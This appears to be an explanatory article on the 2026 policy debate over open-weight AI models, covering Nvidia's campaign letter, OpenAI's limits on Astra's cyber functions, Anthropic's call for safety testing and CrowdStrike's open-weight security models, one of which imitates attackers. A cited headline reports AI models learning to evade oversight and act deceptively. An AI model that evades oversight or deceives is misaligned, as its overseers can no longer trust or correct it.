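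Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign, adds that misuse is "not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company, which sells the processors needed to run advanced AI, also says that defenders respond more slowly when they can't run it on their own infrastructure.

The letter doesn't ask companies to remove the restrictions on their own products. OpenAI had signed it by early August and limited Astra's cyber functions in September. A company can support other people's right to publish weights while keeping its own most dangerous functions from the public. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how it shares Astra. Fortune reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

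Heretic's creator, Weidmann, objects to the kind of arrangement OpenAI chose. He told NPR in May that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. His objection applies whether or not restrictions work, and it is stronger if they work well, because the organisations with privileged access then have a larger advantage.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated a ban. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also rejects the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open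 model ban but calls for testing* that critics, including Sacks, accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its business from cheaper competitors, which Amodei denies.

The Singapore Consensus says that some prevention will probably fail and that society can't rely on it alone once weights are public. In 2026, it made societal resilience a separate research priority. It still recommends safeguards during development and use, because a restriction that stops some attacks leaves fewer for society to withstand.

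Security executives mostly want defenders to get the same technology as attackers. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, says that models approaching the best closed ones are already "in the hands of adversaries", according to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike President Warns AI Models Are Learning To Evade Oversight, Act Deceptively*. CrowdStrike sells products that would meet this need. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced two security models built on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, one for defence and one that imitates attackers. Although its chief executive says the genie is out of the bottle, the company plans to offer them as separate products only through a trusted-access programme, which restricts who can use the attack model.
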